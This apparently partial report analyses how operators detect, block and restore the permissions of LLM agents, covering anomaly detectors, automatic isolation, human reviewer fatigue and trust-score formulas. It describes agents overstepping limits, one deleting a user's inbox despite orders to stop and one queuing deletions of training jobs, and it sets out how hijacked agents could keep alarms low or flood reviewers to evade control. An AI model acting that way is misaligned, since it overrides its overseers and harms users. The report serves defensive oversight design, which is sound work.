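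This comparison needs no history, but keywords are a crude guide to intent. A session described as "read and manage servers" permits every type of operation because "manage" counts as administration. If no keyword matches, Arbiter makes no comparison. A description such as "answer customers' tickets" contains none of the default keywords, so the shop would have to add its own.

#### Lakera

Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes a detector that flags a call only if it is dangerous and nothing in the user's messages or the operator's instructions justifies it. Dangerous calls are those that leak data, widen access rights or destroy resources. If a customer asks about an order and the agent starts exporting customer records to an outside address, the detector flags the export. It does not flag harmless but irrelevant calls, such as loading a branding theme.

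Lakera tells customers to log detections without blocking at first, then tune the settings on their own traffic, and only then start blocking. It says customers typically see a false positive rate below 0.5% after this process, but it does not give the unit for this figure, and the detector was still in beta. If the rate were 0.5% per session, with one hijack in 1,000 sessions and 90% detection, about 15% of alarms would be true. Given the shop's costs, an employee should check such alarms before blocking anything.

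#### Google

Google released Agent Anomaly Detection to selected customers in September 2026. According to *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), it checks all traffic statistically, then uses a language model to examine unusual sessions. Each finding has a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling its tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue, although no single call breaks a rule.

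The product reports anomalies but does not block them. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the product analyses logs separately from the agent's work, to avoid slowing the agent down, and sends its findings to Google's security dashboard. A false alarm therefore can't stop the inventory agent directly, but if the alarm is real, the agent may have copied the whole catalogue before anyone reads the finding.

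Google does offer blocking through a different product. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes a service in which a language model compares each proposed call with the user's request and the company's written rules. If the call fails either comparison, the software replaces it with a denial message. Google recommends trying the service without enforcement first because its verdicts can vary.

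Google therefore blocks only conflicts with the task or the rules, and reports unusual behaviour without blocking it. Shavit's experiment supports this division for hijacks, but not for stolen accounts.

### Graduated sanctions

An operator can also make responses more severe as problems accumulate. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes this for communities of agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent that breaks the rules receives a warning, then a limit on its activity, then a suspension of privileges and eventually a ban. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count for more than poor content. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who identified graduated sanctions as important for communities that manage shared resources.

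People may behave better after a warning, but an agent that keeps no memory between sessions loses the warning when the session ends. The software therefore has to enforce each restriction. Johnson's protocol also notifies the agent's operator, who can repair the agent.

The protocol treats broken agents differently from hostile ones. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias suggests manipulation. An apparently broken agent enters quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine does not count towards a ban, but it has a time limit, after which the normal sanctions apply. In the shop, a similar rule could stop a faulty order database from causing ever harsher restrictions on the support agent.

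Johnson simulated 100 agents to test other parts of the protocol, but the simulation never used the sanctions. Sanctions that begin with a warning would also come too late in a hijack, because the attacker needs only one session to steal the shop's data. The severity of the first response has to depend on the action as well as the agent's record.

### The case for isolating agents automatically

AWS recommends isolating an anomalous agent automatically, within minutes, when an alarm exceeds a set severity. Its guidance lists relying on manual quarantine as a mistake because the agent may keep operating for hours before anyone responds. An agent that makes one call every two seconds can make 900 calls during a half-hour review.

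Speed matters even when a person is watching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

Automatic blocks have prevented larger losses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. The check judges whether an action is dangerous and authorised rather than comparing it with a behavioural baseline, but the case for acting quickly applies to both methods.

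The cost rule supports AWS if the agent keeps working during a review. A reviewer who arrives after the theft can't prevent it, so the choice is between allowing and blocking. At the shop's costs, an 8.3% chance of a hijack is enough to justify a block.

AWS also tries to make a mistaken isolation less harmful and easier to reverse:

1. The software saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, so that investigators have evidence.
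2. It revokes the agent's access by adding a rule that denies every request, while keeping the agent's account role. Stopping the process alone would let someone restart the agent with the same permissions.
3. It notifies other systems, which switch to a safe alternative instead of failing.

The shop might send tickets to employees instead. If this reduced the cost of a wrongful block from $50 to $10, blocking would be better than allowing at any probability above 1%. AWS also recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter.

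The main reply is that software can act quickly without suspending the agent. It can hold the suspicious email and let the rest of the agent's work continue. The attacker then gains nothing from the reviewer's slowness, although one customer may have to wait. This requires a monitor that finishes checking an action before the agent takes it. Zhou and colleagues' test with a web-shopping agent showed that an operator still has to decide what happens if the monitor's result or the reviewer is late.

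Suspending the whole agent also costs much more than blocking one session. A two-hour suspension at the shop holds up about 13 tickets, so at $50 each, a false alarm would cost $650. If an alarm has an 8.3% chance of being genuine, the expected cost of suspension is about $596, compared with $83 for ignoring the alarm. Without a human check, suspension would be justified only if that chance were above 39%. The calculation assumes that false alarms occur by accident. An attacker who provokes them can easily repeat the loss, and AWS's advice to require several people to approve a restart could make each outage longer.

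However, if the agent could delete the order database, causing a $20,000 loss, suspending it would be better than letting it continue whenever the probability that the alarm was genuine exceeded about 3%. AWS's advice would then be right for the alarm with an 8.3% probability, unless the software could hold only the deletion. AWS lets each operator set the severity that triggers isolation, and this choice largely determines whether automatic isolation does more good than harm.

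### How reliable human confirmation is

The cost rule assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of hijacks. People who approve routine requests seem to do much worse. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But a controlled study suggests that people also miss dangerous commands.

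The study involved 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making automatic checks the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automatic check still let 11% of the commands through.

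With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of hijacks, checking would be the shop's cheapest option only between 3.7% and 4.9%. With one who catches 5%, it would never be the cheapest. But the shop's reviewers would probably do better than testers clicking through prompts, because they examine alarms rather than routine requests and spend five minutes on each.

#### What reviewers see

Better information seems to help reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor, but hidden instructions make the agent copy raw invoice data into the file. The request to email that file looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from.

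Each volunteer used one of four displays and judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The fullest displays contained the same facts, either as a log in time order or as a statement of the action's consequence with links to the evidence. The last column below applies the measured error rates to the shop's 8.3% alarm, including the cost of refusing legitimate work:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time | Expected cost per alarm |
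|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | $54 |
| Exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | $46 |
| User's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | $38 |
| Instructions, consequence and linked evidence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | $32 |

Blocking without a check would cost $46, so a check with only a short description would be worse than no check. The advantage of the consequence display over the log was uncertain because the 95% interval was consistent with no difference. Half of the requests were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than they would be at work.

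Unclear approval prompts have contributed to real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear, for example because it showed a script's name but not what the script would do.

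#### Rules set in advance

Yan tested whether people could reduce the burden by deciding in advance. The study simulated a day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. Some of the 113 participants judged every action, some judged only those a model passed to them, and others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

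Participants who judged every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which returned most decisions to them, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Yan did not establish why this group did worse. Some of the excessive actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless, so the results don't show how often people would approve an attack.

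#### Tired reviewers and flooded queues

An attacker can exploit fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no errors on the first 25 requests. After that, the probability of judging a dangerous request correctly falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25)),

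where *n* is the number of requests already reviewed. If the monitor sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give a later attack a 40% chance of approval. If it sent only 26%, the attack had no chance until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Sending every action for review was unsafe even without a flood. On 125 difficult actions, the simulated reviewer and monitor together let through 57% of the dangerous ones when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions. These results follow from a rate of reviewer fatigue that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. Anthropic's testers became less reliable as prompts accumulated, which supports the direction of the effect but not the exact formula.

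The shop's usual 1.6 false alarms a day would not tire a reviewer. But if an attacker provoked about 50 in a row, the reviewer's catch rate would fall to 50% by Turan's formula, and the shop would lose less by blocking an 8.3% alarm than by checking it. The attacker could therefore use false alarms either to get a theft approved or to make the shop block legitimate customers. Limiting how many alarms one customer can add to the queue would make both harder.

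Operators can also save people's attention for the decisions that most need it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and should require stronger confirmation when recovery would be difficult. It also warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of trust, because people may approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

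Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, though the difference may partly reflect ordinary disagreements about how to do the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies another approach, in which software assesses the risk and interrupts people only when the risk is high. The survey found no such system in production as of May 2026, although Anthropic's automatic mode, which became the default for many users that August, comes close.

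## Trust scores that lower and restore an agent's authority

Most of the responses described so far treat each alarm separately, whereas a trust score combines evidence from successive actions. The score falls when an agent behaves suspiciously, rises when the agent behaves normally, and determines what the agent may do. Alarms that are too weak to act on individually can together lead to a restriction, and an agent that lost permissions through a false alarm can regain them without waiting for a reviewer.

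Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* explains how an operator can link such a score to permissions in AgentMesh, part of an open-source toolkit for controlling agents. AgentMesh gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000. With the guide's suggested settings for general business use, an agent needs 200 points to read data, 500 to write it and 600 to send email. A newly registered agent with a verified human sponsor starts at 600. Each anomaly takes 200 points off a behaviour rating that makes up a quarter of the total score, which lowers the total score by 50. The shop's support agent would drop from 600 to 550, so it could look up orders but not email customers.

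The agent can do almost none of its work without email, so whether a trust score avoids outages depends on how far the score falls after an alarm and how quickly it recovers.

### AgentCap's rule

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to permit each of an agent's tool calls. If a call passes every check, AgentCap issues a permit that covers only that action and soon expires. One check compares the agent's trust score with the minimum for that action. Another blocks a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read.

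The trust score *t* lies between 0 and 1, and each outcome changes it:

- after a normal outcome, t becomes t + r(1 − t)
- after an anomaly, t becomes t(1 − d)

By default, *t* starts at 0.8, *r* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.3. An anomaly therefore removes 30% of the score, while a normal outcome adds 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Anomalies include calls that AgentCap refuses and completed calls that the operator's software labels anomalous. A behavioural baseline could supply those labels.

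| Anomalies in a row | Trust score | Default response | Normal outcomes needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.560 | None | 79 |
| 2 | 0.392 | Revoke write access | 111 |
| 3 | 0.274 | Revoke everything and sandbox the agent | 129 |

The last column follows from the formula. Each normal outcome shrinks the gap between the trust score and 1 by 1%, so a gap of 0.726 takes 129 normal outcomes to fall below 0.2 (0.726 × 0.99¹²⁹ ≈ 0.199). At four calls per ticket, the shop's agent would need about 32 tickets, or five hours, to recover.

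A long record of good behaviour gives an agent little protection, because four anomalies in a row lower even a perfect score of 1 to 0.24, which is low enough for the sandbox. A hijacked agent can also exploit the recovery. If it sets off one alarm in every 80 outcomes, its score falls to 0.56 after each alarm and returns to 0.8 before the next. At 640 calls a day, it could set off eight alarms daily without losing write access. Attacks that raise no alarm count as normal outcomes, so they increase the score.

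Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings, changing one parameter at a time. AgentCap sandboxed the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the setting. The size of the penalty, *d*, made the most difference. By the formula, sandboxing takes ten anomalies when *d* is 0.1 but only one when *d* is 0.7. AgentCap approved the legitimate request in every trial, but each trial contained only one, and the researchers scripted the anomalies. The test therefore shows how quickly AgentCap contains a misbehaving agent, but not how often a well-behaved agent would lose permissions over weeks of work.

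They also ran all of AgentCap with real language models on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit and Abbasi and colleagues used. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. These results cover all of AgentCap's checks together, so they don't show how much the trust score contributed. On tasks without an attack, the completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4, because AgentCap sometimes refused calls that the tasks needed. AgentCap's rule also counts each of these refusals against the agent.

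### What false alarms do to an honest agent

The estimates below of how repeated false alarms would affect an honest agent come from Suresh and Gao's formulas, not from their experiments. Suresh and Gao did not calculate this effect themselves.

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's normal actions count as anomalies, independently of one another, and ignore for now the permissions it loses as a result. If its average trust is *m*, the average after the next outcome is

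(1 − p)(m + r(1 − m)) + p(1 − d)m.

The average settles where this expression equals *m*, which gives

m = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + dp).

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, derived an equivalent formula for a different kind of trust score. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, trust settles at ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)). AgentCap's average has the same form, with ω = d/r = 30. Nipu and colleagues used ω = 3 in their simulation, so their scores fall much less:

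| Normal actions wrongly flagged | Average trust, AgentCap's defaults (ω = 30) | Average trust with ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.75 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest agent's average score is about the same as after two anomalies in a row, the point at which AgentCap's default settings revoke write access. Starting from 0.8, the average would fall below 0.5 after 53 outcomes, or about two hours at the shop.

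At a false alarm rate of 1%, the average score stays close to the starting score, but false alarms would occasionally come close enough together to take the score below 0.3. This would happen about once in 7,500 outcomes, so the shop's agent would end up in the sandbox roughly every 12 days.

Lost permissions make the problem worse, because a refusal counts as an anomaly. Suresh and Gao's example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8, the starting score, to send money. Suppose the shop applied that limit to refunds and one false alarm lowered the agent's score to 0.56. The next ticket is an ordinary complaint about a cracked kettle. The agent reads it, looks up the order and tries to pay the refund. AgentCap refuses, and the score falls to 0.40. If the agent tries again, the score falls to 0.28 and AgentCap sandboxes the agent.

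The agent then can't leave the sandbox on its own, because AgentCap issues no permits to sandboxed agents. Without permits, it can't produce normal outcomes, and any further requests lower its score. A person would presumably have to release it.

Graded trust can therefore deny service too, although usually more slowly than a hard block. An outsider needs to provoke three or four flagged calls instead of one, but a single odd ticket might produce that many. The operator can reduce the risk with a smaller penalty, but this also lets a misbehaving agent keep its authority for longer. With ω = 3, an agent that fails one check in ten still has an average score of 0.75.

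Other ways of accumulating evidence have similar limits. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Linux and open-source blog, describes another part of the toolkit that restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, until it recovers. If false alarms counted as violations, an honest agent with a 2% false alarm rate would be restricted most of the time.

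### Sudden and gradual decline

A rule can also respond to how quickly trust falls. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule that lowers authority at once and restores it slowly, which they call the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. It combines an agent's trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R*, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

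g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the possible scores into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. At each time interval, TRAP works through three rules in order:

1. If *g* has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, authority drops at once to the level that matches *g*, unless it is already lower.
2. Otherwise, if *g* has been at least 0.05 above the current level's upper cut-off for three intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
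3. Otherwise, authority stays the same.

The researchers compared TRAP with a symmetric policy, which waits three intervals before either lowering or raising the level and moves one level at a time. The level can fall only if *g* is more than 0.05 below the current level's lower cut-off.

The researchers simulated 100 traces of 100 intervals each. In every trace, the agent's condition was stable until interval 40, then deteriorated, and began to recover at interval 60. In the main experiment, trust dropped at once by 0.20 to 0.40 and stability by 0.10 to 0.25, while risk rose. A later experiment spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted an interval as one of excess authority if the agent's authority level was higher than its readiness score justified.

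| Measure | TRAP | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first restriction, sudden decline | 0 intervals | 2.00 intervals |
| Time from the start of recovery to the first increase in authority | 10.72 intervals | 17.14 intervals |
| Excess authority, sudden decline | 0.8 of 20 intervals | 9.8 of 20 |
| Excess authority, decline over 5 intervals | 18.9 of 20 | 10.1 of 20 |
| Excess authority, decline over 10 intervals | 18.2 of 20 | 10.3 of 20 |
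| Excess authority, decline over 20 intervals | 15.9 of 20 | 9.9 of 20 |

After a sudden decline, TRAP restricted the agent immediately and started to restore authority sooner than the symmetric policy. The faster restoration is a smaller advantage than it appears, because the researchers measured the time to the first increase, not the time to regain the original level. TRAP often drops the agent to a lower level than the symmetric policy does, so the next cut-off is easier to reach. Both policies restored some authority on 99 traces, and on 65 of those they did so at the same time. TRAP also made a larger share of its increases while trust *T* was below 0.60 (55.5%, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric policy).

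Requiring four intervals of evidence instead of two raised TRAP's average recovery time from 9.48 to 11.74 intervals.

#### Why TRAP misses a gradual decline

TRAP can lower authority only through its first rule, which depends on the change in the score since the previous interval, not on how low the score is. Suppose *g* starts at 0.52, which corresponds to level 3, and falls by 0.09 in each interval. After four intervals it is 0.16, which corresponds to level 0, but the agent stays at level 3 because no single fall exceeds 0.10.

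In the simulation, TRAP restricted none of the 100 agents when the decline took 10 or 20 intervals. When the decline took five intervals, TRAP restricted four agents, each after a random fluctuation that exceeded 0.10. The symmetric policy eventually detected almost every decline because it compares the score with fixed cut-offs.

A policy that never changed authority had between 15.4 and 19.1 intervals of excess authority, about the same as TRAP. TRAP's excess was shorter when readiness declined more slowly, but only because readiness took longer to fall below the agent's level. Like a rolling baseline, TRAP can miss a large change if each step is small.

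Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a rule that lowers an agent's authority when its trust score stays low, however slowly the score fell, but they have not tested one.

#### How one bad reading can cost a level

Under TRAP's rules, a single false alarm can also lower an agent's authority indefinitely, a problem the experiments did not measure. Suppose an agent at level 3 has a steady score of 0.52, and a faulty reading puts it at 0.40 for one interval. The fall exceeds 0.10, so TRAP lowers the agent to level 2. The score returns to 0.52 in the next interval, but the agent needs at least 0.55 for three intervals to regain level 3, so it remains at level 2 for as long as its score stays at 0.52. The symmetric policy would have ignored the reading because it lasted only one interval.

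In an earlier study of the same rule, the researchers also found that two agents could have identical trust, stability and risk but differ by three levels of authority because of their histories. An operator therefore can't tell from an agent's level how it is behaving now.

All of these results come from simulated signals. The tests used no language model, and the six levels did not correspond to actual permissions. The explanation of gradual decline follows from the algorithm, so it should hold for any agent, but the recovery times depend on the simulated data.

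### Estimating reliability from a track record

AgentCap's penalty and reward are design choices, and its score is not an estimate of anything in particular. Beta reputation systems instead estimate the probability that an agent will behave well next time. They keep a count α for good outcomes and a count β for bad ones, usually starting each at 1, and calculate

P = α / (α + β).

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, use this estimate to decide whether an agent may handle more sensitive information. The estimate is based on the agent's last 100 operations. Each operation adds a weight to α if it followed the rules or to β if it broke them, and operations on sensitive information have larger weights. The agent becomes eligible for promotion when *P* exceeds 0.98. A violation immediately demotes the agent to the level just below that of the information it mishandled.

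If every operation has a weight of 1, a new agent needs 49 clean operations to qualify for promotion. One violation in the last 100 operations leaves *P* at 100/102, or 0.9804, which is still just enough. Two violations lower it to 0.971, and the agent has to wait until one of them drops out of the last 100. An isolated false alarm therefore does little lasting harm. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest agent's last 100 operations would qualify about 74% of the time. At 5%, they would qualify only about 4% of the time.

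The weights prevent an agent from earning access to secrets through a long run of trivial work, but they can also prevent promotion altogether. If routine operations have a weight below 0.48, *P* stays below 0.98 even after 100 clean ones, and a demoted agent may have only routine operations as evidence. Li and colleagues do not fix the weights, so each operator would have to check whether its own weights block promotion.

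#### Agents that turn bad later

A long good record can also protect an agent that has started to misbehave. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, tested this with scripted agents that write to a shared memory. One type behaved normally for 100 operations, then inserted false information for another 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 needed to write to the memory, because bad outcomes had larger weights than good ones. With equal weights, the score would have ended just above 0.5, and the agent would have kept its access. The test used a Beta estimate, but Bhardwaj describes the memory system itself as using a different formula, which starts at 1 and adds or subtracts small amounts.

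*DynaTrust* (2026) also gives bad outcomes much more weight than good ones, so one clear violation can destroy trust in an agent and only a long series of good interactions can rebuild it. As the false alarm table shows, a higher ω makes false alarms more harmful to an honest agent.

Nipu and colleagues try to detect such agents by scoring several aspects of their conduct separately, including whether their statements are accurate and whether they cooperate. A low score in one aspect lowers the scores that depend on it. In their simulation, an agent remained cooperative while its accuracy suddenly fell from about 90% to 30%. It lost a high-risk permission after 3.1 checks on average, whereas a rule based only on cooperation would never have withdrawn the permission.

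The speed of this response should worry an operator, because a few false alarms might have been enough to remove an honest agent's permission. Under the researchers' formula, three checks can lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.7, so an honest agent's combined score must already have been close to the limit. None of the researchers' three tests of their theory measured how often false alarms removed an honest agent's permission.

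#### Small samples

An agent can have a perfect short record by luck. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore scores an agent by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson bound), so a high score requires a substantial record. An agent with five correct outcomes out of five scores 0.57, and one with 100 out of 100 scores 0.96.

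The same system moves old scores halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. This keeps an agent from relying on a reputation it earned long ago, but it also helps agents with bad records. An agent whose score fell to 0.1 would recover to 0.3 after 30 days without doing anything.

### Trust in each skill

If an agent has a single trust score, evidence about one task affects its authority in all the others. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a separate level of trust for each skill. At the lowest level, the agent only drafts actions. At the next, a person approves each draft. Above that, the agent acts alone while people check a sample of its work, and at the highest level they review its records afterwards. A sales agent might have full autonomy to assess potential customers but only draft contract terms. The paper is a position paper and does not test the proposal.

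*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) similarly proposes promoting an agent in one skill at a time, based partly on how often people have to correct its work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, also proposes automatically demoting an agent for one category of incident when its failure rate in that category passes a threshold, while letting it continue its other work.

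Keeping a separate trust score for each skill limits the damage from a false alarm to one skill, but each score recovers more slowly because it draws on less evidence. Under AgentCap's rule, a score needs 79 normal outcomes to recover from one anomaly. The shop's agent reaches that number in about three hours if every call counts, but needs 30 hours if only refunds count, because it pays about 64 refunds a day.

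Separate scores are also a poor defence against hijacking, because a hijacked agent may misuse any tool it has. If an operator only blocks lookups or lowers trust in them, a hijacked support agent can still email the records it has already opened. An operator could use a score per skill for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that is bad at negotiating contracts may still be good at assessing customers, and restrict the whole session when there are signs of a hijack.

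### Who may restore trust

Lowering trust automatically is fairly safe, apart from the risk of an outage. Raising it gives the agent more power, so the source of the evidence matters more. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that the agent's own session often produces the evidence of success, such as completed tasks and passed tests. If that evidence alone can raise the agent's authority, the agent partly controls its own permissions.

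Their solution is a ceiling that the user sets when first authorising the agent. If the monitoring software proposes a set of permissions, the agent receives only those that are also within the ceiling. In their notation,

P = P_proposed ∩ B,

where *B* is the ceiling. The software can lower authority freely and raise it when the agent meets conditions set in advance, but only the user can replace *B*. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if the software checks every action, correctly identifies its effects and is beyond the agent's control. Changes to the agent matter too. If it switches to a model that the original authorisation does not cover, the software suspends the authorisation even if the permissions stay the same.

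They also argue that success at a task does not show that an agent can resist hidden instructions. This is a serious objection to using trust scores against hijacking. The shop's agent might answer 1,000 tickets correctly because none of them contained an attack, and its high score would be little evidence that it could resist instructions hidden in the next delivery note. A score that covers the whole agent can also restrict it needlessly. If an attacker hijacks one session and the agent keeps no memory of it, the next session may be safe, but the low score would still apply. Trust scores suit lasting problems better, such as a faulty tool, a corrupted memory or a model that often makes mistakes.

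Designers disagree about who should approve an increase. SafeFlow leaves the decision to a verifier, a language model with a higher level of trust, which reviews the agent's history. This avoids waiting for a human reviewer, but hostile text in that history might influence the verifier too. In *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for online shops, the software restores authority one level at a time, after sustained good evidence and only once the original problem is resolved. Restoring it gradually is meant to keep authority from rising and falling rapidly.

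Larsen and Moghaddam let software lower a skill's level after a serious decline in performance but allow only a person to raise it. This prevents an agent from earning authority by deception, but demotions caused by false alarms accumulate until someone corrects them. Three wrongful demotions would take a skill from full autonomy to drafting only, and the work would then wait for people, as it does after a hard block.

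Microsoft's guide combines both approaches. An agent recovers 10 points a day after a policy violation, but an agent quarantined for an anomaly stays suspended until a person reinstates it with a score of 300. At 10 points a day, the shop's agent would then need 30 days to regain permission to send email. The guide forbids agents from changing their own scores, limits increases to 50 points a day and requires at least seven days of observation before promotion to a higher tier. These limits make it hard to gain trust quickly by trickery, but they also prolong the effects of a false alarm unless an administrator overrides the score.

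An agent can also lose trust without any alarm. The guide lets scores decline slowly after a week of inactivity and sets minimums so that scheduled downtime doesn't lock an agent out. The default settings in Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, a preview version, lower scores much sooner and faster. A score loses 5% for every hour since its last update, and an agent needs 500 points to count as trusted. An agent with a perfect 1,000 would fall below 500 after 14 idle hours. If it stopped work at 6 p.m. on Friday, it would have about 40 points left at 9 a.m. on Monday. Each success adds 10 points, so it would need nearly 50 successes to become trusted again. An operator who blocked untrusted agents would have to restore it by hand.

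With a ceiling like Zhang and Zhang's, software could restore permissions that the user had already approved, so an honest agent could recover from a false alarm without waiting for a person. Any permission beyond the ceiling would still need the user's consent. For example, the shop's agent could automatically regain the ability to email customers, but it would need a manager's approval to issue larger refunds than before. A hijacker who waited for the score to recover would regain the same email access, so the ceiling limits the possible harm but doesn't prevent it.
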